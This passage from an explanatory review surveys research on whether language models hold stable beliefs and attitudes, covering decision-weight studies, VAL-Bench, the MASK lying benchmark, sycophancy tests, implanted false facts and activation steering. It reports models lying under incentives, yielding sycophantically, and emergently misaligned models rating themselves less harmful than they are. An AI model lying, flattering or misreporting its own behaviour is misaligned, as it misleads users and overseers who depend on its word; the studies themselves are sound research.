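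For each model setting and subject, they estimated the weight of each attribute from choices in 400 problems, using the formula

logit Pr(choose A) = constant + the sum of (weight × A's advantage) over the four attributes

where A's advantage on an attribute runs from −2 to 2 levels. On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that gave every attribute equal weight. The attribute that the model named matched the one that contributed most to the predicted choice 61.0% of the time.

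The two percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would get half of the choices right but only about a quarter of the attributes. The second figure also understates how well the models did. When the formula predicted the wrong option, its leading attribute favoured the option the model had rejected, so it could hardly match the attribute the model gave for its actual choice. If none of those cases matched, agreement in the rest would be 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

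Many of the mismatches were close calls. Freedman and Toni also compared the attribute a model named with the one that contributed most to its choice. These differed in 42% of cases in the quarter where the two leading attributes were closest, but in only 11% where one clearly led. The models were not naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute less than 1% of the time.

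In some of the mismatches, the model was wrong about what had driven its choice. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred attributes differed, the researchers removed each attribute from the problem in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. The stated reasons were often relevant, but less influential than the inferred ones.

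A model can state a conclusion accurately if it reaches the conclusion by much the same process that guides its decisions. Naming the decisive reason also requires the model to work out how its choice would have changed if an attribute had been different, which it doesn't need to do to make the choice.

A model could also confuse its general priorities with its reasons in a particular case. Suppose its weights are 2.0 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 1.1 for adherence, and the constant is zero. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on adherence, and they tie on durability. The contributions are 2.0, 2.4 and −2.2, which add up to 2.2, so the model chooses drug A about 90% of the time. Safety contributed most to this choice, even though efficacy has the largest weight. If the model named efficacy as its main reason, it would be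 right about its general priorities but wrong about this choice. It might instead name whatever people usually mention when they discuss medicines.

Asking for more detail did not help overall. In separate sessions, Freedman and Toni had the models score how decisive each attribute was, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time. Results were similar for two of the models on a six-attribute problem about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. The formula predicted 85% and 89% of their choices, while the models named the leading attribute in 64% and 56% of cases.

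### Why these results don't extend to attitudes

These studies concern factual beliefs and priorities in structured decisions, not political, moral or personal attitudes. Whether a patient has kidney disease is a factual question, and most of Smolin and Wilder's decision prompts fixed how bad each error would be, so the main unknown was the model's belief. A model's advice on a political question, such as whether to charge drivers, depends both on its factual beliefs and on how much importance it gives to traffic compared with shopkeepers' income.

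To separate that importance from the model's forecasts, researchers could state each scheme's effects in the prompt, vary them, and infer from the model's recommendations how much weight it gives each effect. Freedman and Toni's policy problems come close to this design, but their prompts also told the model to choose the policy with the best five-year outcome for the community. The weights therefore show what the model treated as serving that goal, not whether it favoured the goal itself. A civil servant who opposed congestion charges could show the same priorities as a supporter when asked to design the best possible charge.

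## Positions taken in discussion: assigned sides, pressure and long conversations

The circumstances of a discussion can often explain what a language model says, whatever its attitude. The user may have told it which side to take, given it a reason to mislead someone, or kept disagreeing with it. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the request, the incentive or the other speaker and checking whether the model's position changes too.

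### Opposite requests

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested on a large scale how models respond when users ask them to argue opposite sides. The researchers took English Wikipedia sections about controversies and had a language model turn them into about 115,000 pairs of prompts, all beginning "Explain why". In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers on balance, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. Gupta and colleagues expect a model with a settled view to express it in both replies, which means rejecting the premise of one prompt. A model that only follows instructions will argue each side.

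Another language model scores each pair of replies from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). If the model refuses to take a stance in one reply, the pair scores 0, and if it refuses in both, the pair scores 2. The benchmark then converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

consistency = (average score + 2) × 100/4

| Model | Consistency | Refused one side | Refused both sides |
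|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 235B, with extended reasoning | 57.4 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, without it | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26.4 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Air, base model | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The base model argued for whatever the prompt proposed. The Claude models came close to the highest score one could expect in practice, because the scoring model gave an average of only 81.5 to pairs that the researchers had constructed to agree. (Human annotators gave a sample of them 99.)

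Refusals explain only part of the high scores. They contribute about 30 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 69 points and only 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 68, and the pairs without a refusal average about 70 for both models. Some of those pairs contain no opinions, however. In 15% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 answered both prompts by saying it lacked the information, and the benchmark counts neutral replies as consistent.

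A low score is weak evidence that a model has no attitude. A model could reasonably interpret "explain why you believe" as a request for a persuasive essay and write both sides whatever its view, as with the two speeches about the congestion charge. So among compliant models, the score mostly measures how far a model's stance can override an instruction.

A high score is more informative, for the same reason that Jones and Harris's readers could learn something from a speaker who departed from his instructions. But a model that habitually questions loaded premises would also score high, even on subjects on which it has no view. A model would show a stance most clearly by writing one essay and refusing to write the other. VAL-Bench gives such a pair only 50 points, while a model that refuses both essays gets 100, so one-sided refusals are worth examining separately. Even these may come from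 a rule against harmful content rather than from a view of the issue.

Models, including those that rarely refused, were also more consistent on better-known issues. Gupta and colleagues suggest that post-training data concentrate on prominent controversies. Such training could have given the models attitudes to those controversies, or only taught them set answers.

### Assigned sides

If an instruction to argue one side can hide a model's attitude, letting the model choose its side might reveal it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a prompt that ruled out neutral answers. They treated each model's most common answer in five runs as its prior belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the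 question was paraphrased, which left 145. This method shows little more than that a model states a position consistently, and Carro and colleagues call it relatively weak.

They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models rarely abandoned the side they had taken earlier when the prompt gave no information about the judge, but they frequently did when the prompt described a judge who was likely to disagree with them. For example, a model that had put duty before retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

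The models' earlier answers therefore predicted which side they would choose, until winning seemed to require the other one. The switch shows that a freely chosen side can be poor evidence of a speaker's view when the speaker has another reason to choose it. It doesn't show that the models lacked attitudes, since a person who had to win might also consider the audience.

Carro and colleagues also had the models argue both sides of every question. A different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right, with instructions to stay objective. All four models were more persuasive on the side that matched their prior beliefs. If their beliefs caused this, even an assigned speech would partly reflect the speaker's view, as Jones and Harris's readers assumed.

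However, the judge may just have agreed with the models. Some of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, have an answer that nearly any model would give. The judge also tended to choose the same side whichever model defended it, in 78% of trials on average when a single model answered its questions and in about 85% when two models debated. If the judge picks one side 85% of the time regardless of the speaker, and all four models believe that side, each model will win 85% of its debates on the side it believes and 15% on the other, even if it argues equally well for both.

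Questions on which the models disagree would be a better test. If one model believes a claim and another rejects it, researchers can have both defend it against the same opponent. After adjusting for general debating skill, the believer should do better if belief makes a speaker more persuasive, but not if the judge merely prefers that side.

The quality ratings also suggest that the debate judge favoured one side. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's prior belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a claim one rejects may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison with people holds. An unpopular position may also just need more explanation.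 The models still won more debates when they argued for their prior beliefs, even though GPT-5 rated those arguments lower, which would make sense if the debate judge already favoured that side.

### Statements under an incentive

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test what models assert when a prompt gives them a reason to mislead. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. A pressure prompt makes honesty conflict with another aim, such as protecting an organisation's reputation. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times without that incentive, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If these neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a pressured answer that contradicts them counts as a lie.

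Under pressure, an honest model should keep to its neutral answer or decline to answer, while a model that fits its assertions to the situation should contradict its neutral answer. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). No model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question. The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so it counts evasions the same as honest answers.

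Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also tended to lie more (0.60). Developers have since replaced the models in that comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B was honest on 53.6% of examples before any attempt to make it more honest. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models that handle both images and text, and compared their scores with how often each model won a game as a hidden impostor. It presents the comparison as exploratory and does not claim that MASK reliably predicts skill at deception.

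Calling these contradictions lies assumes that the neutral answer is what the model believes. For factual questions, that assumption is a reasonable starting point. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models' neutral answers passed the consistency checks more often. But three repetitions and two related questions cannot show that a model relies on the fact in other tasks.

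Ren and colleagues also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, after its pressured answers, whether it had told the truth. Among the answers the benchmark had labelled as lies or as honest, GPT-4o's response matched the label 83.6% of the time. This check is not fully independent of the labels, because the follow-up was designed to remove the pressure and so resembles another neutral question. A model that knows the relevant fact could also spot a false statement about it, whoever had made the statement. Showing GPT-4o the same replies as someone else's work would test whether it had any special knowledge of its own lies.

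Even if a model's neutral answer states its belief, the model may say something false out of obedience rather than a willingness to deceive. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some MASK prompts ask outright for disinformation. Others give the model the facts in private instructions that also encourage it to tell the user a false story. A model that complies may be accepting a premise for the task, as Cohen's defence lawyer does. Either way, a statement made under these conditions is poor evidence of what the model believes.

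The benchmark can also miss deception, because it checks only one proposition in each example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses an example where the proposition is that a church's staff know about rodents in the building. A model might say nothing false about that and still lie about something else. When another model read the full transcripts, it often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this is less of a problem for MASK's original purpose of comparing models' general tendency to be honest.

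Unlike many personality scores, the preferences that models expressed in a study by Ren and colleagues helped to predict how they behaved in a different task. The models chose between outcomes, including ten honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and ten dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. The more strongly a model preferred the honest acts, the less it tended to lie in MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52 across all examples. Post-training could have shaped both the choices and the behaviour without one causing the other.

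MASK deliberately leaves out matters of opinion. If a model gave a neutral answer about congestion charges and then praised them in a press release for the mayor, the contradiction would show that at least one answer did not express the model's attitude. It would not show which one, because post-training may have taught the model to sound neutral whenever someone asks about politics.

### Bare disagreement and argument

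Users can also apply pressure just by disagreeing. Someone who holds a view for reasons should change it little when another person merely objects, and more when that person offers a good argument. Someone who is yielding to pressure will move towards whatever the other person seems to want, with or without an argument.

Some models often change their answers when a user questions them without giving a reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, on average, across ten models and seven tasks. The effect varies widely between models. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), o3-mini hardly ever changed its answer after a user said "I don't think that's right", while Llama 3.1 changed its answer more often than any other model tested.

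That second study counts every changed answer as sycophancy, including any change from a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose that a model is right on a share a of questions before the user objects. If it then corrects a share s of its wrong answers and abandons a share c of its right ones,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × s − a × c

For example, suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, then responds to objections by correcting 40% of its mistakes and abandoning 10% of its right answers. It gains 8 percentage points and loses 8, so its accuracy stays the same even though it has changed 16% of its answers. Half of those changes were improvements, and it is sensible to check one's work after an objection.

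*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the distinction between caving in and self-correction depends on how much a model can write. When models had too little room to finish reasoning, both behaved like results of a single tendency to change the answer. When models had enough room, the two were distinct, and self-correction was the larger effect. A benchmark that demands very short replies can therefore make a model look more submissive than it would be in ordinary use.

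Researchers can exclude corrections by using only questions that a model reliably answers correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept questions that three small models answered correctly even after the options changed places. An objection with no content changed 10.7% of these answers for Mistral 7B and 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The third model had too few usable examples. Llama's rate was close to the 32.8% of its answers that changed when the user stated a wrong opinion. The models had already answered these questions correctly and received no new evidence, so most of the changes look like yielding.

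There is less evidence on how much good arguments add. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of five models that handle images, found that the form of the pressure mattered more than its strength. Models gave in 57.9% of the time on average in the "statement" condition, 45.1% under appeals to authority and 39.8% under social pressure. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that sycophancy benchmarks generally use fixed wording for the user's objection. To separate the effect of reasons from that of pressure, a study would have to vary the quality of the argument while keeping the user's apparent opinion the same.

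Such a design matters more for evaluative questions, because they have no agreed answer that would distinguish caving in from self-correction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) can count a model's agreement that 18 − 12 is 6 as genuine because the user's claim is correct, but this test can't be applied when a model agrees that congestion charges are unfair. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that a model may agree out of deference, uncertainty, strategic compliance or a tendency to avoid conflict, and a single sycophancy score does not distinguish between these.

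A researcher could have the same set of arguments shown to the model by two users, one who supports the charge and one who opposes it. A model that responds to the arguments should reach much the same position with both users, while one that yields to the users should agree with each of them. Carro and colleagues mention work by Kabir and colleagues that treats a model's ability to defend a position under argument as a sign of how deeply it holds a belief. But a rehearsed answer could also survive any number of objections, so never changing position would not be enough to show an attitude.

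### Long conversations

A longer conversation gives a model more text that could change its answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again in the same context. In some tests, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, or did its own research online, before answering survey questions on subjects such as gun control. They also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which each possible action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

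| Percentage of cases that shifted | Stated position, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated position, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

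A model may also change its answer by chance. If it chooses between two options and picks one with probability p each time, two independent answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.86, this is 24%, so a model with a fixed lean could produce shifts as large as GPT-OSS-120B's without any influence from the debate. But this probability is never more than 50%, so chance alone can't explain why 72.7% of GPT-5's stated positions shifted when another model tried to persuade it by offering information.

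Geng and colleagues report that models' stated positions generally moved towards the politics of what they had read. Random changes would have no consistent direction, so this suggests that the shifts were not just random. Online research had less effect (shifts of 2% to 11%), perhaps because the research program collected short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

The debates are harder to interpret. Geng and colleagues avoided giving the models characters to play, but they asked each debater to take a side and convince the other. A model's answer afterwards could reflect the arguments, a concession to its opponent, or a role it was still playing.

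To test whether specific information caused the shifts after reading, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each question. The shifts did not consistently shrink, and the researchers conclude that the text's broader framing mattered more than specific information. The result only weakly supports this conclusion, because they removed at most 200 sentences, which leaves most of a long book and probably much of its argument. In one comparison, Grok 4 shifted in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts without those 200 sentences, and also in 90% after reading only those sentences. Either part was apparently enough to cause a shift, at least in this small set of cases.

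In tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated positions changed early in the conversation, while their behaviour kept changing as it went on. Overall, 54.7% of stated positions and 40.6% of behaviours shifted, but these rates don't show whether both shifted in the same cases. If the shifts were independent, both would occur in about 22% of cases, and many of the changes in stated position would come without a change in behaviour.

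The models chose their actions with the earlier text still visible, so that text could have influenced their statements and their behaviour separately, as the visible questionnaire did in Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy test. Taking the second measurement in a fresh session would remove the pressure, but it would also remove the arguments. A fairer test would give a fresh session only the arguments, as unsigned notes. If the model still reached the new position, the arguments would be enough to explain the change. If it returned to the old one, something else about the conversation must have contributed.

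When a model changes its position in a conversation, even for good reasons, the change normally ends with the session, whereas a person who changes her mind after reading a book keeps the new view. Drift in conversation is therefore evidence about a particular instance, and about how easily text can move the answers the weights initially produce, but it does not show that those initial answers lacked a stable source.

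### A choice the model never wrote down

In all these tests, the model can look back at what it has already said. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether models keep to a choice they have not stated. They used a version of the guessing game in which, according to Shanahan and colleagues, a model may never have settled on an object. One model secretly picks one of ten numbers, or one of ten things such as animals, and may answer only "yes" or "no" as another model tries to guess it.

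After each turn, the researchers made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there which item it had picked. The main game continued without this question, so the model's answer could not influence its later replies. A model that had fixed its choice at the start should name the same item every time, while one that works out a suitable item whenever it is asked may name different items, as long as each fits the answers so far.

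The models' choices changed in 17% to 100% of turns when the items were numbers and in 11% to 38% of turns with the other items. Every model changed its choice in at least 94% of its games. Random sampling does not explain the result for most of the models, because the researchers always took the most likely token.

GPT-4o named a different number in 43% of turns, yet a model that checked the transcripts found no contradictions in any of its games. Its answers were consistent with each other even though they weren't based on a single choice. Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep its choice steady. After training, it changed its choice in 14% of turns, down from 37%, but every game still contained a contradiction.

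Luo and colleagues conclude that models lack stable internal goals, but the game mainly tests memory. The model can't write its choice down, and it computes each reply afresh from a transcript that contains only questions and one-word answers. The researchers report that the choice stayed stable when they put it into the context. Models that reasoned privately before replying did not do consistently better, possibly because services often delete earlier reasoning before the next turn. A person with severe amnesia would also lose track of a secret number but could still consistently dislike congestion charges.

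A model needs memory to stick to an arbitrary choice, because nothing else favours 35 over 62. It would not need memory to repeat an attitude held in its weights, because it could reach the same evaluation each time. Researchers could adapt the game by giving a model ten transport policies and telling it to pick the one it considers best, again without naming it. If the model kept naming the same policy in the side branches, it might have a lasting preference, or it might be repeating the most common recommendation in its training text. Unlike changes among arbitrary numbers, frequent changes of policy would count against a settled preference.

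## Changing the model: training and internal activations

A researcher who changes a model knows part of the cause of its later answers in advance, while one who only questions it has to guess. Suppose one copy of a model gets extra training on risky bets and an identical copy does not. If only the first copy then calls itself a risk-taker, the training explains the difference. The researcher still has to find out what the training changed, since it might have produced a liking for risk, a preference for large numbers or just a new way of talking.

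### Training a behaviour and asking about it

Jan Betley and colleagues used this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on new examples. In one set of examples, the model chose between two options in invented situations, and the right answer was always the riskier option, though no example labelled it as risky. When the researchers later asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, the model answered "Risk-seeking", in an exchange that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes. Models trained to write code with security flaws could also describe what they had learned to do, as could models trained to play Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get another to say a secret word without saying it first.

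*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these three experiments with open-weight models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. The models' answers matched their training 100% of the time for risk, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words. The researchers also transferred the internal change produced by risk training to a model without that training and asked it about insecure code, then did the reverse. The models admitted to the behavior they were asked about only 10% to 22% of the time, so the training had not made them admit to just anything. However, a model could pass some of the questions without being aware of its training. One question asked for the title of a film containing the secret word, which a model could supply if training had merely made the secret word "ring" more likely to come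 up.

Blandfort and Pawar's finding that self-reports mostly describe chatbots in general doesn't explain these results well, because general knowledge of chatbots would hardly lead a model to call its own code insecure. It explains an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues even less well. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. (Freedman and Toni's models did worse, but they had to explain single choices, not state general weights.)

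Another test is to reverse a model's behaviour and check whether its self-description changes too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful much more widely. They trained the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves on traits such as good or evil.

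| Average score from 0 (harmless) to 1 | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero on both measures. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But retraining on correct trivia answers cut self-rated harmfulness by 77% and measured harmfulness by only 39%, mainly because the two smaller models did not fully recover. An auditor who relied on their self-ratings would have approved models that still gave harmful replies. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model could score high on that measure and still describe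 its usual behaviour accurately.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to train four models to describe themselves accurately by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviours in the records. But the training also changed those behaviours, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. The improvement also did not extend broadly to other behaviours or other ways of asking.

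None of these experiments shows that a model observes its own tendencies. Training might instead produce both the behaviour and the description, for example by making the idea of risk more prominent in everything the model writes. The model would then choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without either answer depending on the other. Campbell saw talk and action as two products of one disposition, so on his view the description would still be evidence of the tendency. But the description would stop being reliable if later training changed one more than the other, as may have happened with the smaller GPT-4.1 models.

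### Implanting a claim

With factual beliefs, researchers can insert a claim that a model would otherwise reject, then look for its effects in tasks that never mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events. Others contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. They compared three methods:

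- Prompting: the model's instructions present the claim as true. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Mechanistic editing: a program alters selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning: the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

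To test whether a model relied on the false baking temperature, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the claim by telling the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find errors in a passage that contained the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

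Mechanistic editing often changed one aspect of a claim but not its consequences. Prompted models and document-trained models both used the false claims in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the claims, while the document-trained models generally kept them, except when a claim contradicted basic knowledge, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. A prompted claim therefore resembles what Bratman calls acceptance, because the model reasons from it for as long as the conversation requires and gives it up when the instructions change.

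Models can repeat a claim convincingly and still fail these tests. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions and multiple-choice items, but did badly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make prompting more effective by training models on documents that agreed with facts stated in the prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the claims held up less well under repeated objections than claims implanted by document training.

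Training can also produce a rehearsed answer. In one comparison, every model trained on 40,000 documents about a claim, but the variety of the documents differed between models, from paraphrases of a single description to many different kinds of text. Variety made little difference to how the models answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly increased their use of the claim in related reasoning. Rewording the direct questions alone could not have distinguished a model that had learned the paraphrases from one that had absorbed the claim more widely.

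The model trained on the false law of gravity was inconsistent in another way. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. Schwitzgebel would probably call this an in-between case.

Resistance to challenge is not always a sign of belief either. The researchers also implanted claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and found that up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had little effect on the claims. But the model rarely reversed any conclusion it reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false. Some of the claims' apparent robustness may therefore come from a general tendency to keep early conclusions.

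Slocum and colleagues note that these experiments tested beliefs about facts, not normative beliefs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* provides some evidence about political attitudes. It reports that fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations shifted models' views less on questions further from the training topics, but still affected their behaviour on a task measuring gender bias.

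### Reading and changing activations

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' activations, which form long lists of numbers at each step of processing. To see how researchers read and alter them, imagine a list of only two numbers, h = (2, 1). A direction is another list of the same length. A probe of the usual kind multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. If its direction is p = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is

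2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

Researchers train the probe on examples, such as true and false sentences, to find a direction that gives one group high readings and the other low ones. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running. Adding three times s = (0.8, −0.6) changes h to (4.4, −0.8), and the probe's reading becomes

4.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 2

The reading has not changed, because p and s are perpendicular. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. Two directions picked at random, each a list of 4,000 numbers, typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. A cosine near zero therefore means the directions have little in common, not that they conflict.

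A probe can detect information that the model never uses. If later steps in the example depended only on the reading along s, the reading along p could distinguish true sentences from false ones perfectly while having no effect on the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief therefore require the state to help produce the model's behavior. Researchers have to test for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Even then, a large change may create activations that would never occur in normal use.

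In Slocum and colleagues' study, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the false claims as true, whether the claims were introduced by a prompt or by training on documents. Yet the models often abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so a probe classifying a claim as true does not show that the model has a lasting belief in it. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a mixture of implanted and ordinary statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones introduced by document training, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

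Slocum and colleagues suggest in their summary that if a probe can identify the falsehoods, the model may in some sense "know" that they are false. In the full paper, they are more cautious, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may therefore have detected a trace of how the model learned the falsehoods rather than disbelief in them.

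Steering also helps explain the self-descriptions that Betley and colleagues studied. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices. The training mostly pushed the activations along a single direction, even when the model read an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For the safe model, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers left the weights unchanged and trained only a steering direction on the choices, the model's self-descriptions also matched those choices.

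This result supports the idea that training produces a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour in parallel, since the same internal change can affect both. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead interprets the result as evidence that these self-reports are partly introspective. In both interpretations, an internal change causes the report. They differ on whether the model detects the change or the change simply makes certain words more likely, and this experiment can't settle which is right.

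A general push should be less useful to a model describing behaviour that depends on circumstances. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The models learned this behaviour almost perfectly, but were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had found that models could report having a trigger, so this ability may depend on the model or the training.

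### Steering risk-taking

In a later study, *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same steering changes both self-report and behaviour. They steered four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. Their earlier work had shown that a visible questionnaire can change how a model behaves in a task. This time, they gave the questionnaires and tasks separately and applied the same steering direction at the same strength in each.

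The first task is a version of the card game from their earlier study, with 32 face-down cards. In the second task, the model decides how many times to pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point. The first questionnaire is a 44-item Big Five inventory that never mentions risk. The researchers scored it using the typical personality profile of people who take risks. The second questionnaire asks how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things.

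They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. To measure an effect, they pushed the model towards risk and then away from it, and compared the difference in results with what random directions produced. The table gives median effects in standard deviations of the random results. An effect had to exceed 3.5 standard deviations to count.

| Source of the steering direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
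|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as to flip as many cards as possible | 6.2 | 6.9 on the personality inventory, 33.4 on the risk questionnaire |
| Situations in which the model itself had chosen more or less risk | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take or avoid risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Making a model describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it take more risks. Neither kind of description had a large enough effect on choices in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Directions based on the model's own choices changed its choices in every case but barely affected its self-reports.

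Task instructions no longer seemed to be an exception once Kocielnik and colleagues removed features unrelated to risk, which left only 32% of the effect on choices. The most important of these features was a preference for large quantities, which would make a model turn over more cards regardless of its willingness to take risks. The directions based on the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, but only 7% carried over from one task to the other. They therefore appear to represent how to play a particular game, not a general willingness to take risks.

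This makes the lack of a link between self-report and behaviour less surprising. None of the nine methods clearly isolated a general tendency to act riskily, so the models may have had no such tendency to report. A large 2017 study by Renato Frey and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with other tasks.

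The directions that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-reports. When the researchers subtracted the overlap, the directions kept between 92% and 102% of their effect. So changing a model's choices does not necessarily change its self-reports, or vice versa.

Perpendicular directions can still affect the same later steps in the computation. The researchers tested for this by also removing other groups' directions from the model's activations throughout its processing, and effects fell to between 32% and 61% of their original size. That suggests some shared processing, but it may only be the processing a model needs to give any numerical answer. Removing features such as quantity and answer format during the questionnaires almost eliminated the steering effect, but also changed the models' answers without steering.

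Finally, the researchers combined one direction that moved choices (B) with one that moved self-reports (S):

combined direction = (1 − β) × B ± β × S

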